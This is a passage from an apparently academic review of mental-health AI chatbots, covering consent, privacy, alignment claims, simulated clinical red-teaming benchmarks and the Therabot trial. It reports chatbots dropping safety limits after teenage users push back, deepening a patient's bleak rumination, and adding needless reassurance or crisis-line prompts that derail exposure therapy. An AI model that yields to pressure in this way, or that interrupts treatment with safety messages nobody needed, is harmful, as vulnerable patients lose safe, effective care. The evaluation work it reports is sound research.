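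Risk would therefore be a better basis than purpose for deciding which experiments need review and consent. An operator could test two wordings of an appointment reminder without either, but should get independent review and specific consent before it experiments with how the model answers someone who feels hopeless. The measure of success also needs review, because an operator that picked whichever prompt brought more people back the next day could favor prompts that make people dependent. This matters in practice for companies such as Grow Therapy, which compares prompts in live use.

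### The Koko dispute

The best-known dispute of this kind involved Koko, a nonprofit service on which people ask other users for emotional support. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help support about 4,000 people. According to Gizmodo, users could have "Koko Bot" draft a response, which they could then edit, send or reject. The humans in the loop were therefore other users, not clinicians.

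Morris reported the results as if from a study, in posts quoted in New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*. Across about 30,000 messages, recipients rated the AI-assisted ones significantly higher than the ones people had written alone (p < .001), and response times fell by half. Koko then withdrew the feature. Morris explained that "it didn't work" once people learned a machine had helped write the messages.

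Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people in distress. Morris told Gizmodo that they had misunderstood, because the sign-up process had explained the feature and each AI-assisted message carried a note that it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". This is hard to reconcile with the original posts, which described people learning of the AI's role, because the note would already have told them about it. People may have seen the note without realising that a language model had written the sympathetic sentences, in which case Koko disclosed the AI without telling them what they needed to know.

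According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, critics objected that no IRB had reviewed the experiment, while Morris maintained that it was exempt from informed consent. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* adds that he considered consent unnecessary because users had accepted the standard user agreement. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz notes that AI experts disagreed because mental-health support is sensitive.

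Koko may well have been outside the Common Rule if it had no federal funding, but that is different from being exempt under it. The exemption that seems closest, for brief and harmless behavioural interventions, covers only adults who agree in advance, and Koko's website says that most of its users are adolescents. A general user agreement is also a poor substitute for consent, because a person who accepts it while seeking help in distress has no reason to expect an experiment. Koko could have complied with the law and still lost the trust of the people it wanted to help.

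### What patients need to know

Some laws already require disclosure. Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots requires the supplier to tell users that the chatbot is AI before they first use it, after a week's absence and whenever they ask. In Illinois, a therapist who uses AI to record or transcribe a session must first explain the AI's purpose in writing and get the patient's consent.

Patients using a monitored service should know that they are talking to software and who may read the conversation, which could include the treating clinician, the operator's safety reviewers and staff at the model supplier. The operator should explain in ordinary language what sets off an alert, who receives it, whether that person may contact a relative or the emergency services, and how soon someone will review it.

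The last point affects safety as well as rights. Someone who believes that a clinician is reading her messages may type that she has taken an overdose and wait for help. If staff don't check alerts until nine in the morning, she is less safe with a vague promise of "clinical oversight" than if she had been told plainly that nobody reads messages at night.

A single agreement at sign-up is a weak basis for months of monitoring. *Digital doppelgangers in psychiatry* (2026), an article on detailed digital models of individual patients, points out that a patient's ability to make decisions can fall during an episode of illness, when monitoring may be most useful. It recommends ongoing consent that patients can change or withdraw, together with advance directives. For example, a patient with bipolar disorder could record while well that her psychiatrist may see her messages if she stops sleeping,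 even if she objects at the time. The service would still need a rule for deciding when the directive takes effect, because the software can't treat every objection as a symptom.

### Confidentiality and monitoring

Researchers faced a conflict between intervening and protecting privacy before chatbots became common. *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research* (Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues, 2020) lists duties to monitor participants for adverse events and intervene, obtain informed consent, protect privacy and make machine-learning models more transparent. A service can intervene only if it monitors people closely enough to notice when they need help, which requires collecting some of the most sensitive information a person can disclose.

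Human therapists promise confidentiality with stated exceptions, mainly for serious danger. A chatbot service can make a similar promise, but it has to scan every message to find the exceptions. Patients may also say less if they know their messages are scanned. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, most young people who asked chatbots for advice had told nobody about it. Some might switch to an unmonitored chatbot if they expected a parent or clinician to read their messages. Stronger monitoring could then detect more danger among the remaining users but miss it among those who left. Operators could study how many users would leave, which is still unknown.

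*OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that when parents link their accounts to their teenager's, OpenAI alerts them in a narrow set of high-risk situations, which it extended to eating disorders in August 2026. The alerts contain limited information, and parents can't read the conversations. This protects some of the teenager's privacy, but a parent may learn that something is wrong without learning enough to know what to do. The approach also depends on the parent being a safe person to tell.

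Clinical services can give different parties different levels of access. Software could scan all messages, a clinician on duty could see those around an alert, and an emergency contact could learn only that the patient needs help. Patients can't have a free choice about every part of this, because switching off crisis detection also switches off on-the-loop oversight. An operator can reasonably make that monitoring a condition of the service if it says so clearly. It can't justify doing the same for training models, running research or sharing data with other companies, and should ask for consent to each of those separately.

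### Who controls the data

US health privacy law leaves much of this to the operator. The main statute, HIPAA, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and certain of their contractors. Vale (2026) points out in *Building the Moral Infrastructure of Mental Health AI* that most consumer mental-health apps fall outside it. In *Data mining for health*, Martinez-Martin, Insel and colleagues (2018) had already warned about this gap in digital phenotyping, the use of phone and wearable signals to measure mood and behaviour. Research participants gave informed consent to this, but existing frameworks did not clearly cover the same technique in a consumer product.

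Balcombe and colleagues treat data security, retention, access, use in model training and processing by outside companies as separate questions, though privacy policies often combine them. Eva's opt-in memory uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant stored notes and adds them to the model's input. The notes never change the model's parameters, so the operator can delete a note without retraining the model. An outside model supplier could still keep a copy of the input, and the operator would need a contract to prevent that.

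All of these protections concern individuals. Data sovereignty is the right of a community to govern data about itself, and Balcombe and colleagues treat it as a separate, collective right. They draw on four sets of principles:

| Principles | Community | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | Indigenous peoples internationally | Collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility, ethics |
| Maiam nayri Wingara | Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples in Australia | Indigenous data sovereignty and governance |
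| OCAP | First Nations in Canada | Ownership, control, access, possession |
| EGAP | Black communities in Canada | Engagement, governance, access, protection |

Individual consent can't replace this collective right. Suppose a hundred people from one Aboriginal community each agree to let a service analyse their conversations, and the operator publishes a finding about suicide risk there. The resulting stigma may affect everyone in the community, including those who never used the service. A collective right would let a community body refuse the analysis, set conditions or decide how to report the results.

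Individual and collective rights over data can conflict. A member of a community may want to contribute data to research that its representatives reject, or may not accept that those representatives speak for her. An operator also has to find out which body has the authority to decide and give it a real power to refuse, because without that power the community is only being consulted and does not have data sovereignty.

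### How developers settle ethical questions

Mira Vale, a sociologist at Washington University in St. Louis, has spent six years studying how developers of these tools deal with ethical problems. Her University of Michigan profile describes extensive ethnographic fieldwork and interviews across the United States. The developers she describes bring philosophers and clinicians into their teams, commission studies of consent and privacy, revise safety features and repeatedly call for more regulation.

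Vale is mainly interested in the working assumptions that people in the field make without noticing about what counts as evidence, who may judge it and which problems developers are responsible for. She calls these assumptions the field's "moral infrastructure". Her main example is the view, which she met repeatedly in academic digital psychiatry, that behavioural data from sensors are more reliable than what patients say. One psychologist said she prefers not to take self-reports at face value because "people are very unreliable".

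Vale argues that trusting phone data over a patient's own report is a moral choice presented as a method, because it determines whose account of distress has authority. If a patient says she feels desperate while her phone shows normal sleep and movement, a service designed this way may not respond.

The evidence hardly justifies putting sensors ahead of self-report, though the psychologist is right that people forget, exaggerate and conceal. In one study in the review by Wang and colleagues, language models that classified depression from phone and wearable data outperformed older methods but reached at most 61.1% accuracy. Researchers also commonly check such classifiers against questionnaires that patients fill in, so they still rely on self-report.

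Vale sees something similar in general-purpose chatbots. Product and safety teams decide what a chatbot says to someone who mentions self-harm, when it offers a crisis line and when it ends the conversation. Clinicians sometimes advise them, but there is rarely any public process. Vale argues that if companies reach similar answers, these will become the standard of care in practice, and regulators will find them hard to change later. This part of her argument is more tentative. It relies on what companies have published, not on fieldwork inside them, and she doesn't say how many of the people she studied shared the psychologist's view.

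### Alignment plausibility

One response to Vale's concern is to require developers to state their values and show how those values shape the product, which *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) proposes as a standard for regulators. Commercial chatbots are designed to be helpful and keep people engaged, but good psychological support often needs friction, such as withholding reassurance that would help someone keep avoiding what they fear. Companies have mostly added safeguards after visible disasters, which leaves dependence and other cumulative harms largely unaddressed.

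Williams and colleagues argue that society trusts human therapists because of their professional codes, long training and continuing supervision. They want an equivalent of each for AI.

For a foundation model, the equivalent of a professional code is an explicit statement of values. Developers can't train a model directly on "what is good for this person", so they use substitutes such as user ratings, which can be misleading. For example, healthcare systems that used the cost of care as a proxy for need produced racial bias. Clinicians, regulators and users can at least dispute values that are written down.

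Some AI companies train models on a written "constitution", but Williams and colleagues consider these documents too general for clinical use. They propose a clinical constitution, which the clinical professions would write with help from people with lived experience. It would put long-term wellbeing before immediate reassurance, autonomy before dependency and honest engagement before "collusive validation", meaning agreement that keeps a problem going. It would allow for different therapeutic approaches and cultures while setting a minimum standard for models' behaviour.

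Training can fail to instil these values in the model even if the constitution is excellent. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced, a judging model compares possible replies against the written principles. A reward model learns to imitate the judging model, and the chatbot learns to score well with the reward model. If the judging model has learned to favour agreeable answers, it may score replies as if "support the user's autonomy" meant "agree with the user", and the later stages will copy the mistake. Williams and colleagues therefore want rewards for appropriate friction, less stigmatising source material, measurements at every stage and clinicians' help in labelling the training examples. They acknowledge that reliable tools for those measurements are scarce.

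Oversight, the counterpart of supervision, would involve monitoring users across sessions for signs of dependence or reinforced beliefs, providing a way to escalate concerns and report adverse events, and sharing the findings with the people responsible for the model's values and training.

Together these make up alignment plausibility, a structured demonstration that a system's values, training and oversight are consistent with safe and positive outcomes, supported by evidence from before and after release that the system behaves accordingly. The claim would apply to a whole product for a defined use and population, not to a foundation model in general. Williams and colleagues illustrate it with TheraGPT, a fictional therapy product whose developer makes one claim for each level and supports it with evidence.

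The approach borrows from safety engineering, where a developer can argue that a system is incapable of harm, that outside controls prevent harm, or that the system can be trusted. The first argument fails because a therapy chatbot can produce harmful words. Outside controls are not enough because filters can block a dangerous message but cannot stop a user from becoming dependent through harmless ones. The developer must then argue that the chatbot can be trusted, which Williams and colleagues admit is the argument the field is least equipped to make.

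They see an immediate use for it in Australia. The country's Therapeutic Goods Administration has said that general-purpose AI used for a medical purpose may count as a medical device. Developers would then have to prevent people from seeking health support through their products or show that the products are safe for that use.

### Testing the analogy with biology

The name comes from biological plausibility, a manufacturer's argument that its product works through a known causal pathway. A cuffless blood-pressure monitor, for example, reads changes in light absorption that track blood flow. If the mechanism makes sense, a good result is less likely to be a coincidence.

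Williams and colleagues concede that the comparison is uneven, because physiology is a mature science and the measurement of alignment is not. They argue that a demanding standard would push developers to develop the missing science. That could happen, but a regulator that adopted the standard too early might receive well-written documents that nobody knows how to check.

A plausible mechanism doesn't show that patients benefit. For example, it seemed reasonable that psychological debriefing, in which people talk through a traumatic event soon afterwards, would prevent post-traumatic stress disorder, and many organisations offered it. Trials of single sessions found no such protection, and in some, the people who were debriefed did worse. A chatbot could likewise follow a sensible constitution faithfully and leave its users no better off. Williams and colleagues ask for evidence that the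 system conforms to its values and don't reject outcome data, but they describe the three claims as "together sufficient" to support trust that TheraGPT will benefit its users. That goes too far unless the evidence includes how those users fare.

Choosing the values is also harder than the comparison suggests, because therapists disagree about what a good response is. Suppose someone with a fear of contamination asks for the tenth time whether a door handle is safe. A therapist who uses exposure would decline to reassure him, while a person-centred counsellor might focus on the fear and let him direct the conversation. Testers would have little basis for failing either response under a constitution that permits both, and requiring the first would mean choosing one school of therapy over another. The proposal's own example of gently challenging distorted beliefs comes from cognitive therapy.

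A developer could handle this by naming the approach its product follows and agreeing to have the product tested against it. The shared constitution would then cover only what nearly all schools of therapy reject, such as encouraging a patient to depend on the therapist. This would be consistent with tying the claim to a particular product.

The evidence about how a foundation model learned its values belongs to its supplier. A service operator could write a clinical constitution, put it in the system prompt and monitor every conversation, yet still be unable to support the claim about how the model was trained. Regulators would have to require suppliers to share that evidence or accept a case that largely lacks one of its three parts.

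## Clinical testing before release

A service operator can test how a finished system behaves even if the supplier won't explain how it trained the foundation model. Testing can't responsibly start with people in crisis, so testers increasingly use simulated patients. One language model plays a person seeking help and talks with the chatbot for many turns. A second model, called the LLM judge, then scores the transcript against a rubric that clinicians wrote or helped to write.

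This is more demanding than language-technology researchers' usual practice. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 mental-health papers from that field. Half relied only on generic metrics, such as accuracy or word overlap with a reference text, but a chatbot can do well on word overlap and still miss a hint about suicide. More than half of the papers had no human evaluation.

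### How a simulated test works

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is an open-source test from Spring Health, a US mental-health company. It covers only suicide risk. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) explain in *VERA-MH* that it scores whole conversations because people may disclose suicidal thoughts late, indirectly or in passing. A reply that is harmless once can also become unsafe if the chatbot keeps repeating it without addressing the risk.

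The test has three steps:

1. A language model plays 100 personas, who differ in age, isolation, history of suicidal thoughts and willingness to disclose them. Thirty are at high risk, thirty at medium risk and thirty at low risk, and ten with no risk serve as controls. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona, each with up to 30 turns.
2. An LLM judge rates each conversation on five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the person to human care, converses supportively and respects the limits of AI.
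3. The software reports how often the chatbot earned each rating on each dimension, rather than a single pass or fail.

The judge works through up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, starting with the most serious failures. When it finds a failure, it records the rating for that dimension and moves to the next. A chatbot earns "best practice" only if the judge finds no fault. In an earlier version, the judge received the whole rubric at once, and nobody could tell why it had chosen a rating. Developers can now see from the questions which behaviour to fix.

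Early simulated patients were unconvincing because they wrote polished paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers instructed them to write as their personas would and to leave when the chatbot had nothing more to offer. Many conversations now end in apparent frustration.

VERA-MH evaluates only the chatbot's text, not pop-ups or alerts that reach staff outside the conversation, so having a clinician on call doesn't affect a service's result. It also treats every conversation as new, so it can't detect most cumulative harm.

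### Checking the judge against clinicians

An automated score is useful only if clinicians would have given roughly the same one. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked for this agreement on 90 simulated conversations with three general-purpose models. Six licensed clinicians rated the conversations, with three independently rating each one.

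The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The LLM judge's agreement with the three clinicians' consensus was 0.81. This higher figure doesn't mean the judge is better than a clinician, because a consensus evens out individual differences and so is easier to agree with than any one clinician.

Both figures are good for this kind of work, but the conditions were favourable. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, trained together on the rubric and received general feedback between batches. They gave mixed ratings for the realism of the simulated users and for how well the conversations reflected the intended level of risk. The study also used an earlier version of the test, with ten personas instead of 100. Bentley and colleagues call for outside validation of newer versions. High agreement shows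 that people and software can apply this rubric consistently, but the study didn't address whether chatbots that score well on it prevent suicides.

LLM judges do worse with looser questions. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four LLM judges with three human experts on 10,000 replies, each rated from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The judges systematically gave higher scores than the experts. They were reliable on guidance and informativeness, less precise on empathy, and sometimes unreliable on relevance and safety. An operator that asks a judge "How safe is this reply?" may therefore get an inflated score. VERA-MH's narrow questions probably help, since its developers found that they made both clinicians and judges more consistent.

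### Following simulated patients over several weeks

In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (February 2026) tried to capture the slower harms that VERA-MH leaves out, using a method they call automated clinical red teaming. In red teaming, testers look for ways to make a system fail, sometimes by pressuring it or trying to talk it out of its rules. Here the pressure came from simulated patients with alcohol use disorder, who attended up to four weekly sessions.

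The 15 personas combined five types of alcohol dependence, taken from a large US survey, with three levels of readiness to change. Each time the chatbot replied, the model playing the patient interpreted the reply in light of the persona's beliefs. Before answering, it updated ten scores, such as those for hopelessness and craving, recorded a reason for any change and chose a way of coping. Between sessions, it wrote a journal of the patient's week and selected any adverse events, such as a relapse, dropout or suicide attempt.

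The patients met four AI therapists. One was ChatGPT with almost no instructions. Two others were ChatGPT and Gemini, each with a detailed prompt for motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change. The fourth was the popular "Psychologist" persona on Character.AI. The two controls were an AI instructed to be harmful and an official US booklet about drinking, which the patients read in instalments. Automated measures covered the patients' recovery, their relationship with the therapist, fidelity to motivational interviewing, the handling of crises and adverse outcomes.

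Each condition had 30 simulated courses of therapy. Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place, because simulated patients dropped out or died by suicide. Every patient of the harmful AI left after one session, which suggests the measures can recognise very bad care. However, the harmful AI also had fewer recorded suicidal crises than the other AI therapists, which is misleading because its patients probably left before they could express one.

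The totals for the other five conditions were:

| Condition | Adverse outcomes | Suicides | Severe psychological crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, minimal prompt | 217 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini, therapy prompt | 262 | 1 | 2 |
| Character.AI | 268 | 4 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, therapy prompt | 362 | 1 | 12 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

Adverse outcomes rose by two-thirds when ChatGPT was given the therapy prompt, which was meant to make it safer and did lead to more questions about risk. Steenstra and colleagues suggest that playing a therapist may weaken a model's general safeguards. Gemini did much better with the same prompt, so an operator can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will be safe on another. Which system is safest also depends on the outcome measured. ChatGPT with a minimal prompt had the fewest adverse outcomes but more suicides than either system with the therapy prompt, although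 there were too few suicides for a reliable comparison.

The transcripts are more informative than the totals. Character.AI's persona often worked within a patient's bleak metaphor instead of questioning it. When one patient compared depression to a flooded mine, the chatbot kept suggesting ways to move through the mine while the patient became more detached from reality. Steenstra and colleagues call this co-rumination, and a test of single replies would probably miss it.

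It is harder to judge how well the results apply to real patients. Six professionals and three graduate students, all with knowledge of treating substance use, rated the realism of 30 transcripts at 3.77 out of 5. One thought a simulated patient sounded "like a dramatic Disney movie". The simulated patients also completed standard questionnaires, and their answers closely matched their assigned traits. But the model's prompt included those traits, so the match shows consistency rather than resemblance to real people.

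The outcomes were a language model's predictions of what would happen next. The study had no untreated group, so it is unclear whether the booklet made patients worse or they would have deteriorated anyway. It also had no human therapist for comparison, which several of the experts who later tried the study's dashboard wanted.

### Changing one reply at a time

A patient's behaviour can also determine whether a chatbot stays safe within a single conversation. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect for users aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the team expanded into 983 variants. A simulated teenager talked with the chatbot until the chatbot offered help, set a limit or asked about something the teenager had held back. The software then copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. For example, she accepts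 in one copy that the chatbot can't diagnose her, and keeps asking in another.

The team ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. They tested each chatbot both with no added instructions and with a prompt that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first. An LLM judge applied 22 criteria, one at a time.

Chatbots broke several limits more often when users pushed back. Without the added prompt, pushback raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for mental-health diagnosis and 9.7 for medication advice, and more than 80% of the chatbots got worse. With the prompt, the increases were 4.0, 9.9 and 7.7 points. In one conversation, a 16-year-old with nightmares about past abuse asked whether they had PTSD. The chatbot declined to say several times, but after the teenager complained of being sent away, it answered that PTSD was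 likely.

Across all criteria, the failure rate was 43.3% without the prompt and 24.9% with it. These are worst-case figures, not the share of ordinary conversations that went wrong, because a chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any variant.

The prompt helped most with behaviour it mentioned. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, though many of the improved replies only partly met the criterion. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Models can follow an instruction to avoid fostering dependence fairly easily, but telling them to put safety first doesn't help when they haven't recognised the danger.

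Recognising the danger wasn't enough either. Nine of the chatbots saved the reasoning they produced before replying. Replies failed 66% of the time when this reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it mentioned the risk but didn't include all the necessary steps, and 14% when it included every step. Testers should therefore check both whether a chatbot notices a risk and what it does about it.

Ten clinicians checked the judge's decisions on 30 conversations, and the judge matched their majority 91% of the time. Most of those cases only concerned whether a criterion applied. On the 58 replies that both the judge and the majority graded, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.66. The clinicians' agreement with one another was only 0.55, partly because they differed on how far a chatbot should probe for risks that a teenager hasn't raised. Clinicians, but no teenagers, also assessed how realistic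 the simulated teenagers sounded.

### When a reassuring reply undoes treatment

VERA-MH and SAFE-Teen both reward a chatbot for responding to danger and guiding people to help, but the same behavior can do harm in some treatments.

Prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, is the clearest example of how reassurance can undermine treatment. People with the disorder often avoid memories of the trauma, which brings quick relief but keeps them from learning that they can bear the memory. In imaginal exposure, the patient recounts the event in detail while the therapist keeps attention on it and asks for distress ratings. The patient gradually learns that the distress is survivable without escape or rescue. If the therapist interrupts at the worst moment with "you are safe" and a breathing exercise, the patient feels better because the recounting has stopped, and this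 relief strengthens the avoidance that the treatment is meant to break.

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether language models make this mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 122B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-OSS-20B each replied to 250 moments from synthetic exposure-therapy conversations. Another model had classified 12 of these moments as routine, 57 as involving distress, 175 as close to a crisis and six as involving imminent risk. Three LLM judges scored every reply, and no clinician scored any.

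Each cell below gives two scores from 0 to 1. The first measures therapeutic appropriateness, meaning how well the reply fits what a therapist following the protocol would provide. The second measures fidelity to the current phase of treatment.

| Model | Routine | Distress | Close to crisis | Imminent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 0.94 / 0.78 | 0.95 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.57 | 0.72 / 0.11 |
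| Qwen | 0.78 / 0.53 | 0.80 / 0.53 | 0.61 / 0.36 | 0.33 / 0.00 |
| Gemini | 0.83 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.58 | 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.33 / 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.75 / 0.39 | 0.69 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.23 | 0.22 / 0.06 |

Three of the models scored at least 0.89 at every level for acknowledging the patient's distress, so a test of warmth would not have revealed the problem. In one scenario, a patient relives a car crash. The reference reply, from a model trained on the protocol, only asks for a distress rating. Qwen's reply instead tells the patient that they are safe in the room and guides them through a slow breath.

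Early calming of this kind was the most common fault. In 274 cases, models mentioned crisis lines or emergency services during a controlled exercise, and only two of those came from Sonnet. In 49 cases, Gemini treated a memory as a present emergency. For example, it told a patient recalling a hostage situation to follow instructions from the authorities on the scene.

The second part of the study tested four models on 146 cognitive restructuring exercises, in which they had to challenge a patient's unhelpful thought and write a more balanced alternative. All four scored well overall, from 0.93 to 0.96. BN and colleagues then made 29 harder versions by adding statements such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself" to everyday problems. Qwen and Gemini stayed at 0.95, while Sonnet fell to 0.84 and GPT-OSS to 0.74. GPT-OSS left many exercises unfinished. Sonnet usually completed them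 but added a safety check, which lowered its score for avoiding unnecessary safety messages from 0.99 to 0.61.

The general finding about exposure therapy is convincing, because the faulty replies contradict the logic of the treatment and many of them occur outside the imminent-risk group. The steep fall at imminent risk is much less certain, because it is based on only six scenarios, or 18 judgements per model, and the paper gives Sonnet's appropriateness there as 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another. One of the six was the hostage memory, although imminent risk was supposed to mean acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model that sorted the scenarios may have confused memory with reality, as Gemini did. A good therapist would stop the exposure if a patient were about to attempt suicide, so low fidelity to the treatment would be correct in that case.

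The judges also applied different standards. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average appropriateness score of 0.52, while GPT-5.4 gave 0.90. Opus penalised replies that interrupted the exposure, whereas GPT-5.4 tended to grade replies as ordinary supportive conversation. Their agreement on false reassurance was no better than chance, which is a problem because the study was largely about reassurance. Having a few therapists score even 50 replies would have helped to settle which judge was right.

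BN and colleagues attribute the failures to safety training, which rewards models for soothing people and pointing them to help. This is plausible, but the study could not test it because it compared four finished models and no versions without that training. The models also ranked differently in the two parts of the study, although the paper reports the same ranking. Sonnet did best in exposure therapy but came third in the harder restructuring exercises, where Qwen and Gemini did best.

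### Caution against therapeutic value

Two reasonable tests can lead to opposite ratings of the same reply. After the patient mentions thoughts of self-harm, Sonnet completes the exercise and then asks about safety. BN and colleagues count that question as interference, but under VERA-MH, failing to clarify possible suicide risk has "high potential for harm". Qwen and Gemini, which their study presents as robust, could therefore fail VERA-MH for continuing as if the patient had not mentioned self-harm.

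VERA-MH is more convincing in this disagreement, because few therapists would hear a patient mention self-harm for the first time and move straight to a problem with housework. BN and colleagues have a stronger case in exposure therapy, because the patient has agreed to a treatment that is expected to cause distress.

The right reply depends on what the system is for and who else is involved. If a therapist has assessed the patient, planned the exposure and is present to stop it, the software can reasonably stay silent while the patient's distress rises. A general chatbot that receives the same message lacks this information, and reassuring someone unnecessarily is a smaller mistake than ignoring a real emergency. Operators therefore need to define the system's role before they choose a rubric. A product that offers exposure therapy should pass both kinds of test, including scenarios that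 check whether it can tell a painful memory from present danger.

### What a passing result is worth

A failure in simulation is stronger evidence than a pass. Steenstra and colleagues argue that if a chatbot reinforces a simulated patient's delusion, it could do the same with a real patient, however artificial the simulated one was. A chatbot that passes may still fail with real patients, who conceal things, misunderstand questions and may return every night for a year, whereas the longest simulation covered here lasted four sessions.

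A service also has to show more than safe conversation. READI (Readiness Evaluation for AI–Mental Health Deployment and Implementation), a set of criteria from Stade and colleagues, covers safety, privacy, equity, engagement, effectiveness and implementation. Even a perfect result on VERA-MH would cover only part of the safety component. According to BN and colleagues, a review by Gaus and colleagues applied READI to 114 studies of systems that interact with clients. On average, the studies met 1.3 of 12 criteria, and a third met none. Only 18% had a way to detect acute risk, and 16% screened for harmful output.

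Good results on one quality don't guarantee good results on others. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose and six specialised mental-health models on eight qualities, including crisis response, privacy and resistance to flattery. None did well on all eight, and the specialised models had marked weaknesses in tasks involving risk. A model therefore needs testing even if its supplier says it was built for mental health.

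Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Developers can adjust a model to a public rubric without making it safer in other situations, and Steenstra and colleagues warn that companies may then advertise the score. VERA-MH makes memorising harder by generating new conversations for every run, although its questions are public. Mock and colleagues withhold their full scenarios because some involve abuse or suicide methods, which also keeps developers from training on them. The models change quickly too. BN and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, and by November SAFE-Teen was testing Sonnet 5.5.

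These studies mostly tested general-purpose models, though benchmark results exist for purpose-built products such as Ash. An operator needs to test its own combination of model, prompt and filters, and to repeat the tests whenever one of them changes. It should keep some test scenarios private, have clinicians outside the company score a sample of the transcripts, and decide in advance which failures would stop the release. Simulations can continue after launch, as in the auditing method SIM-VAIL, but they can't show whether patients get better. That requires a trial with real patients. The trial should start small, and clinicians should read the conversations and be able to step in.

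## Clinician approval of each output

In a small first trial, clinicians can read every conversation. Under some frameworks, a clinician would also check each output in ordinary use, which is called human-in-the-loop oversight. Vermont wrote a version of this into law in 2026. The value of this oversight depends on whether the clinician sees the output before the patient does and still reads carefully after a hundred good drafts.

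### From draft to decision

For a session summary, the process usually has four steps:

1. The model drafts the summary from a transcript or notes. The software keeps the draft out of the patient's record.
2. The clinician opens the draft next to its context, such as the transcript, earlier notes and questionnaire scores.
3. The clinician approves, edits or rejects the draft, or asks for a further assessment.
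4. The software logs the draft, the model version, the decision, the reviewer and the time.

*Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* (Roca, Zangri and colleagues, 2026) describes Psypilot, an assistant for psychologists that presents its output as a draft. It retrieves guidelines and case notes, shows its references so that the psychologist can check them, and keeps a log. The paper recommends that software require clinicians to actively confirm or edit anything with clinical consequences. Otherwise, a busy clinician can approve a note by not objecting. The paper acknowledges that the platform as a whole still needs independent evaluation.

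An approval log shows only that somebody clicked "approve". It is more useful if the operator also checks how long reviewers spend and how often they change anything, because a clinician who approves forty summaries in ten minutes hasn't compared them with the transcripts.

The timing of the check matters even more in a conversation with a patient. Suppose a chatbot drafts a reply telling a patient to halve her dose of lithium. A clinician who reads the reply before it is sent can delete it, but one who reads it an hour afterwards has to reach her before her next dose and persuade her to ignore it. People call both checking before sending and checking afterwards "human-in-the-loop", including in descriptions of the best-known trial in this field.

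### The Therabot trial

The Dartmouth team began developing Therabot in 2019. An early version, trained on internet forums, responded to a user's depression by saying it wished life were over. Another, trained on videos of therapy sessions, mostly said "mm-hm" and blamed the user's mother, as Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, recalls in Depresh Mode's *Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson* (2025). The team then wrote its own training dialogues, and a second expert reviewed each one.

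*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025, *NEJM AI*) reports a trial of the chatbot Therabot. The researchers used online advertisements to recruit 210 US adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, the app prompted the Therabot group every day to talk to it, and for another four they could use it without prompts. People in this group sent an average of 260 messages each and spent about six hours with the app.

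Among people using the Therabot chatbot, symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). People on the waiting list improved too. National Elf Service's appraisal of the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, compares the two groups' depression scores on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After four weeks, scores had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points, so the waiting list had improved by more than half as much as the Therabot group.

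The remaining difference is substantial, and the effects on anxiety (0.84 standard deviations at four weeks) and weight concerns (0.82) were large by the usual convention. But participants knew which group they were in, and a waiting list is a weak comparison. About 27% were already receiving other treatment. The sample was also well educated, and people who answer an advertisement for an AI therapist are probably more open to one than most patients.

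Dartmouth staff read Therabot's replies only after it had sent them, so no one approved a reply before the participant saw it. If a reply was inappropriate, staff contacted the participant to correct it. Jacobson says that the team monitored every message in near real time, and that he read nearly all of them himself during the first half of the trial and didn't sleep much. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* calls this the most rigorous human-in-the-loop approach among the studies it reviewed, most of which reported no human monitoring.

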